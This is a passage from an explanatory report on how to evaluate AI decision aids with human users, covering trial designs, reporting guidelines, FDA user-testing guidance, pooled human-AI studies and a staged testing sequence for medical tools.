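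The double wedge avoids this bias, but it gives less precise estimates. In simulations where people increasingly followed the AI, it needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising decisions did if the habit was strong, and about 3,700 if it was weak. The median trial in the review had 89. For a trial of that size, Wang and Baiocchi's simpler alternative, in which each person gets the AI either always or never, is more realistic. It uses everyone to estimate the global effect but can't separate the other three effects. The double wedge also assumes a fixed algorithm that recommends a single decision, so researchers would have to adapt it for language models, whose answers depend on what the user types.

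### Length and obsolescence

A longer study can capture habituation and outcomes that take time to develop, but the software may be out of date before the results are published. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their last patient in July 2025, and the journal accepted their paper in June 2026. They describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time.

Some findings, such as the clinicians' tendency to follow well-founded alerts only in part, should still hold when the model changes. How a workplace introduces a tool and what staff can do with its advice also don't depend on the model's version.

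Researchers can also reuse the cases by running a newer model on the stored records to see where its advice would differ, then testing those differences in a small user study. The rerun shows whether the advice has improved, but not whether clinicians would follow it. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the clinicians' notes with the AI's responses and the patients' outcomes, after removing identifying details. They also offer a working copy of the whole system for up to three years, with a $700 set-up fee and a charge of up to $500 a month.

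Researchers can also let the software change during the study. Vasey and colleagues accept this in early studies if researchers make the changes safely and report them. In a comparative trial, changes are questionable unless the protocol provides for them. A protocol could define the tool as a service with regular updates, which is closer to what a hospital buys, but the result is then an average over several versions.

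### Analysis

Realistic studies include people who ignore the tool. The usual approach is intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the arm to which they or their clinician were randomly assigned, whether or not the clinician used the advice. This preserves the benefits of randomisation, but the result depends on both the quality of the advice and how often people followed it.

Wang and Baiocchi show how to estimate the effect on only the decisions that people changed to match the AI:

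effect per changed decision = change in accuracy ÷ change in agreement with the AI

Suppose accuracy is 70% without the AI and 73% with it, and agreement with the AI's answer rises from 60% to 70%. The effect is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. For yes-or-no questions, 65 of every 100 changed decisions became right and 35 became wrong. The calculation requires the software to run invisibly in the control arm so researchers know what it would have advised. It also assumes that seeing the AI's answer never makes anyone reject it when they would otherwise have given it, which may be false for experts who distrust the software.

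Researchers should also choose their main comparison in advance, because studies in real workplaces produce many results. Agweyu and colleagues compared the arms on nine measures of how clinicians managed specific conditions. The only significant difference was that clinicians with AI classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% compared with 54%, p = 0.023). They suggest that the AI may have led clinicians to recognise that some of these patients already had diabetes. But they did not correct for multiple comparisons, and with nine independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one result being significant at the 0.05 level is 37%.

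### What reporting guidelines ask for

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that Vasey and colleagues developed with 151 experts, covers small, early studies in which medical AI affects the care of real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe the intended users and how the tool fits into patients' care. They should also report on safety, how people worked with the tool, and how users' performance changed with experience, or explain why they did not measure that change. Clinicians count as study participants under the guideline, along with patients, because their experience can affect the results. The guideline has no items on users' trust or on how understandable the output is, because experts have not agreed on how to measure either in medical AI.

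The CONSORT-AI guideline for randomised trials, published by Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) as *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, adds 14 items to the standard checklist. Under these items, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used, what expertise users needed, how the output contributed to decisions, and how the team dealt with poor or missing data. To meet this last item, a report on the Thai eye clinics would have to explain what happened to patients whose photographs could not be graded. Researchers should also analyse the AI's errors or explain why they did not.

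Most trials report most of this information. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI and found a median concordance of 90%, although only 10 trials mentioned using the guideline. The algorithm's version was among the items most often missing, a serious gap when models change every few months. But a trial can report every item and still be unsound, for example if it has three participants and no control arm. Vasey and colleagues warn against treating adherence to DECIDE-AI as a sign of quality.

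### What device regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on user testing of medical devices in May 2026. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, describes three categories of application:

- For some changes to an existing device, a summary of the company's evaluation is enough.
- If the device has no critical tasks, or a change doesn't affect them, the company explains why. Critical tasks are those where a user's mistake could cause serious harm.
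- Otherwise, the company may have to submit a full report, including a test with users. This depends on how complex the device is to operate, whether similar designs have a history of use, and how well existing safeguards control the risks.

*Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (Federal Register, 2026) states that the guidance is not binding, and the FDA generally did not expect companies to follow it before August 2026. Lenz advises companies to have test results ready even if they think they don't have to submit them, because FDA reviewers usually expect to see the results.

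These tests check whether the intended users can operate a device safely, so a decision aid can pass without improving anyone's decisions. The FDA has also published a draft on AI-enabled devices. According to *FDA's Human Factors Expectations* (Henry and Forton, 2026), the draft includes detailed advice on designing the interface and testing it with users.

Some decision aids are exempt from medical device rules. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which ones US law has excluded from the definition of a medical device since 2016. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA now puts more emphasis on showing professionals the details that matter for a decision without overloading them. Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so Agweyu and colleagues did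 not have to apply for permission to test the tool as a medical device.

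## User studies set against technical evaluation

User studies take so much time and money that researchers look for substitutes. They may give people an easier task, replace the people with a model, or rely on the decision aid's own accuracy. A substitute is useful only if its results predict what happens when professionals use the aid.

### Predicting the AI instead of doing the task

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested forward simulation, a popular substitute task in which people predict an AI's output. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. In one online experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In another, people did the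 real task, judging the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI.

There were two kinds of explanation. One showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
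| Real task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks, and their accuracy at predicting the AI did not indicate that seeing similar meals would help them catch its mistakes. Most people who did the real task preferred seeing the ingredients, so a developer who relied on their opinions would have chosen the explanation that made them less likely to catch wrong advice.

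Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. Predicting an AI's answer requires studying the explanation, but someone judging a meal can accept the recommendation without doing so. A small follow-up supports this: eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay closer attention.

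The participants were members of the public, so the experiments don't show how badly this substitute would mislead researchers studying professionals. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments, and the main results held.

### Simulated fraud analysts

Martin and colleagues replaced the fraud analysts with random forests. For each type of explanation, they trained a model on 1,000 past payments to recognise fraud from the information an analyst would see: the payment data, the score and the explanation. They then tested it on the 500 payments the real analysts had reviewed in that arm. The table shows regret, the share of possible revenue lost to errors. The analysts' figure for the score alone differs slightly from the 8.9% in the original study.

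| Information shown | Simulated analysts | Real analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Data and score | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

No explanation significantly improved on the score alone in either column. Martin and colleagues take this match as early evidence that simulations can help researchers choose which explanations to test on people. This evidence is weak because both studies were too imprecise to detect a modest effect. Their estimates also conflicted for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, where regret was lower than with the score alone for the simulated analysts but higher for the real ones.

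The simulation was no better than the fraud score at predicting which payments a real analyst would call fraudulent. Its AUC was 0.68 to 0.73, compared with 0.70 to 0.73 for the score. The simulation also couldn't show the effects on speed and confidence, which were the clearest effects in the user study.

Such a model measures how much useful information an explanation contains. If it can't extract anything useful from 1,000 examples, a busy analyst probably won't either, unless the analyst has information the model lacks. A simulation can also suggest designs worth testing. When Martin and colleagues hid the payment data, regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2%) but rose to 15.2% with LIME. Analysts might therefore save time by reading only the score and the TreeInterpreter explanation, but this would need testing with analysts.

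Language models are more flexible stand-ins because they can read a whole case and give reasons for a decision. But they may not respond as professionals do, and in the study by Lukassen and colleagues even meaningless explanations made them more confident. Researchers should first check a simulated professional against completed user studies. These should include some in which the aid clearly changed people's decisions, because a simulation can match a null result just by being imprecise.

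### Better than the human, better than the AI, or both

In the meal experiment, people were right 46% of the time without AI and 74% of the time with explained recommendations. That is a gain of 28 points, yet the AI alone was right 75% of the time. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, define the two gains that matter here:

gain over the human = assisted human − human alone

gain over the AI = assisted human − AI alone

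A hospital whose doctors will make the decision in any case needs to know how much better they decide with the software than without it. If the hospital could also let the software decide alone, assistance is worth keeping only when doctors using the software do better than both doctors alone and the software alone.

Khosravi and Huo calculated both gains from 8,723 judgements in six clinical settings, four from the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues and two from a study of melanoma, a skin cancer. Each judgement was a probability p that the disease was present, which they scored as 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the disease was present and 0 if not. A doctor who says 80% scores 0.96 if the disease is present and 0.36 if it is absent. The table shows the average gains multiplied by 100, with 95% intervals derived from the reported standard errors.

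| Setting | Gain over the clinician | Gain over the AI |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray, repeated sessions, no history | +0.6 (0.1 to 1.1) | −1.8 (−2.8 to −0.7) |
| X-ray, repeated sessions, with history | +0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8) | −1.4 (−2.7 to −0.2) |
| X-ray, immediate second look, no history | +1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | −2.5 (−4.2 to −0.7) |
| X-ray, immediate second look, with history | +1.1 (−0.4 to 2.5) | −1.6 (−3.0 to −0.1) |
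| Melanoma, AI support | +8.4 (6.3 to 10.5) | −2.1 (−4.2 to 0.1) |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | +7.1 (5.0 to 9.2) | −3.3 (−5.4 to −1.2) |

In all six settings, assisted clinicians did better than clinicians alone and worse than the AI alone. The AI's lead ranged from 1.9 to 3.2 standard errors, so Khosravi and Huo overstate it when they describe it as far larger than its standard error. The six settings come from only two experiments, so they are not independent confirmations. In the X-ray settings, the AI's lead was smaller when radiologists had the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if people contribute most when they have information the AI lacks.

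A coding benchmark gave the opposite result. An AI agent alone completed 0.67% of the tasks, programmers alone completed 18.89%, and the two together completed 31.11%. The benchmark's developers designed it for collaboration, so it probably has a larger share of tasks that an agent can't complete alone than ordinary programming does. Still, the result shows that a technical score can be misleading. Someone who saw only the agent's solo score would probably have rejected it, even though programmers completed about 12 more tasks in every 100 with its help.

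### Measuring the missing comparisons on a budget

Once an organisation has adopted a tool, it sees only the results of assisted work. To find out how the person or the AI would have done alone, it has to repeat the task, which Khosravi and Huo call a replay. They propose a method for choosing which tasks to replay on a fixed budget.

Suppose a company's engineers have completed 1,000 tasks with an AI agent, and the company can afford 500 replays. In a small pilot that tried every task three ways, engineers with the agent beat engineers alone by 10 percentage points and the agent alone by 5. Confirming a gap half as large takes about four times as much evidence, so if all replays cost the same and all results are equally hard to predict, the company should buy about 400 agent-only replays and 100 engineer-only replays. This ignores the uncertainty that replays can't reduce. Within each comparison,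 tasks are more likely to be replayed if they are cheap to replay and their results are hard to predict. Other things being equal, a task that costs four times as much to replay is half as likely to be replayed.

The company then combines predictions for all the tasks with corrections from those it replayed. Suppose an engineer and the agent together solved a task, which counts as 1, and the company predicts a 70% chance that the agent alone would have solved it. Without a replay, the estimated gain over the agent is 1 − 0.7, or 0.3. If the company replays the task and the agent fails, the prediction was 0.7 too high. The company replays only 40% of tasks with the agent alone, so it multiplies the correction by 1/0.4, or 2.5. The estimate becomes 0.3 + 2.5 × 0.7, or 2.05. No single task can have a gain that large, but over many such tasks the estimates average 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 2.05, or 1,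 which is the true gain. Poor predictions therefore make the result less precise but don't bias it.

The company concludes that the combination beats both alternatives only if the lower confidence limits of both gains are above zero. In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, this method correctly led to that conclusion 77% of the time, compared with 65% for a standard method that ignores how close each comparison is. When the two comparisons were equally hard, the new method did worse than the standard one, at 39% compared with 44%.

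Replays suit tasks that someone can repeat. An engineer who already knows the solution can't redo the task fairly, so the company needs a second engineer. A hospital can ask another doctor to read the same X-ray, but it can't repeat a patient's treatment from the same starting condition.

### What the pooled studies found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

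Assisted people did better than people alone, with an effect size (g) of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. But assisted people did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). A small part of this loss may be a statistical artefact, because picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to slightly overestimate how good the better performer is.

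The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
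| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A technical score is therefore more informative alongside the score of the people who will use the tool. No one could have predicted from the AI's score of 73% alone which of these combinations of people and AI would succeed.

Explanations, displays of the AI's confidence and the type of participant made no significant difference on average. Human-AI combinations did better when people created something, such as a text or an image, than when they chose between options. Only three experiments gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In more than 95% of cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings mostly concern that arrangement, with AI from before mid-2023.

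The pooled analysis by Feuerriegel and coauthors measures how language models affect physicians' diagnoses. Its first version, with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations, found a g of 0.20 (interval 0.12 to 0.29). Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports that an update through June 2026 increased the number of studies from 15 to 42 and found a g of 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27). With an effect of that size, the average assisted physician would score higher than about 59% of unassisted ones. The estimate barely changed in a year when the models improved a great deal, but published studies lag behind the models. Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings. The analysis compares physicians with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians with AI did better than the AI alone.

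The benefit varied between models and medical fields. It can also depend on how the advice is written, as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports for radiology cases. Physicians who saw a model's standard output were 5.0 points more accurate than those without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the format of the advice had a large effect overall. A score for the model's answers does not measure such differences.

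### What technical evaluation does well

A developer can run a new version of a model on thousands of stored cases in a day, at little cost, and compare it with the old version on the same cases. To repeat a user study, researchers must find new participants or wait until the earlier ones have forgotten the cases.

Technical evaluation can also cover rare conditions. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, a clinic with 100,000 patients will have about ten cases, while a researcher can collect hundreds from records elsewhere. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) first compared four language models on 40 rare diseases and then gave one model's suggestions to 42 physicians. Testing all four models with physicians would have required many more participants or much more time from each.

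Researchers can use technical results to work out how much an aid could help if they also have the professionals' unaided answers. If people always choose between their own answer and the AI's, their accuracy can't exceed the share of cases in which at least one of the two is right. In the hotel example, people were wrong 45% of the time and the AI 27%. If their errors were independent, both were wrong in about 12% of cases, so perfect choices would have given 88% accuracy, compared with the 69% people actually reached with the AI's help. If the AI had been wrong only on reviews that people also got wrong, the maximum would have been 73%.

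This makes technical evaluation useful for ruling tools out. An aid that is wrong whenever its users are wrong can't correct them, however well they use it. This limit does not apply when people and software build something together, as in the coding benchmark, or when a wrong suggestion leads someone to think of the right answer.

### If AI alone does better

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla challenge the need for AI-assisted physicians. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks, including diagnosis and the management of chronic disease. They also argue that when AI is consistently better than people, having people correct it tends to make its results worse. If they are right, studies of AI-assisted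 physicians measure a way of working that hospitals should abandon.

The pooled results from Vaccaro and colleagues and the six clinical settings support the claim that people tend to worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them. But this evidence comes from experiments in which people used AI assistance. A benchmark score, however high, can't show whether a physician's changes to the AI's decisions help or harm.

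Much of the evidence that AI outperforms physicians comes from simulated cases. For example, International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) describes a system that was more accurate than generalist physicians and chose cheaper tests in a controlled simulation. The physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI will often do better when someone has already selected the relevant facts. But he argues that real patients often don't know which facts matter, and cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse with prompts from laypeople than with written cases.

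Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer him in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), which Wachter published. They object that the laypeople in the Oxford study were passing on someone else's symptoms, so important details got lost. They also cite a study in which expert physicians gave Google's AMIE favourable ratings for drawing out patients' complaints 97% of the time, compared with 50% for physicians, although actors played the patients. Their best evidence comes from 461 real online visits, in which physicians could see the AI's treatment recommendations but still made worse ones. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that these patients had simple complaints, that the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases, and that the physicians judging the recommendations were not blinded.

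Wachter expects AI to eventually learn to handle messy cases. His remaining disagreement is about what physicians offer besides diagnosis and treatment, and how much patients will continue to value it.

Evidence from real clinics can also differ from a review of the records. When Abaluck and colleagues tested a language model in Nigeria, academic physicians who later reviewed a selected sample of cases saw improvements in the management of long-term risks. But laboratory tests and assessments by physicians at the clinics showed no significant improvement on average. The physician Sumant Ranji argues in a reply to the JAMA essay, *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, that better scores on measurable tasks don't necessarily mean better care. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, where notes improved without a proven gain for patients.

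Accountability is another reason to keep studying assisted professionals. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, notes that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability rules assume a supervising human. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), who is liable for an AI's errors remains largely unaddressed. As long as a clinician has to approve the AI's plan, the patient's care depends on what that clinician does with it, so a study should measure how many of the AI's errors the clinician catches and how many new ones they add.

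Better models also help only if people use them. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites a March 2026 American Medical Association survey. Among physicians who used AI, 39% used it to summarise research or standards of care, but only 17% used it to help with diagnoses.

Emanuel and coauthors have the better case for tasks where the AI can gather all the facts itself and the law allows it to act. Patients would then be the intended users, so an application-grounded study would have to test the AI with them. For other tasks, a study arm in which the AI decides alone becomes more important as models get stronger.

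### A sequence of tests

Developers can avoid wasting professionals' time and exposing patients to bad tools by starting with the cheapest tests.

| Stage | What to do | Stop or redesign if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stored records | Run the software on real records, including rare and poor-quality ones, and compare its errors with those of professionals | It misses dangerous conditions, or its errors overlap so much with the professionals' that it can't help them |
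| 2. First users | Watch a few professionals think aloud through simulated cases | They misread the output |
| 3. Controlled study | Compare professionals using the aid with professionals using their normal resources, include some wrong advice, and score the AI alone | The aid adds nothing useful to normal resources, or wrong advice does more harm than right advice does good |
| 4. Silent run | Run the software on live cases without showing anyone the output | Accuracy drops, alerts are too frequent, or advice arrives after the decision |
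| 5. Small live study | Let a few teams use the aid, and record safety, use and workload | It causes serious harm, people ignore it when it could help, or they can't act on its advice |
| 6. Randomised trial | Compare what happens to the people affected, with and without the aid | It does harm, or the results rule out a worthwhile benefit |

A low score for the AI alone should not end testing at the first stage if people will build something with the software. Simulated users can help choose between explanations before the controlled study, but the evidence for them is too weak to justify dropping a whole tool based on their results.

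The controlled study shows how much people gain from right advice and lose from wrong advice, and the test on stored records shows how often the advice is wrong. The aid breaks even when:

share of wrong advice = gain from right advice ÷ (gain from right advice + loss from wrong advice)

If right advice raises accuracy by 6 points and wrong advice lowers it by 24, the aid has no net effect on accuracy when 20% of its advice is wrong (6 ÷ 30). Researchers should set a stricter limit if the errors that wrong advice causes are more dangerous than the ones that right advice prevents.

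If professionals using the AI do better than they normally do but worse than the AI alone, the aid can still go on to live testing in settings where a person must make the decision. The result is also a reason to try dividing the work differently, such as by letting the AI handle the cases where people's changes usually make its answer worse.

Researchers should decide in advance the smallest benefit that would make a tool worthwhile, and abandon the tool if the confidence interval falls entirely below it. A lack of statistical significance is not enough reason to abandon the tool. If the interval includes both zero and the smallest worthwhile benefit, they need a larger study.

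Whenever the model changes, the developer should go back to stage 1, and also to stage 3 if the new version often gives different advice or presents it differently.
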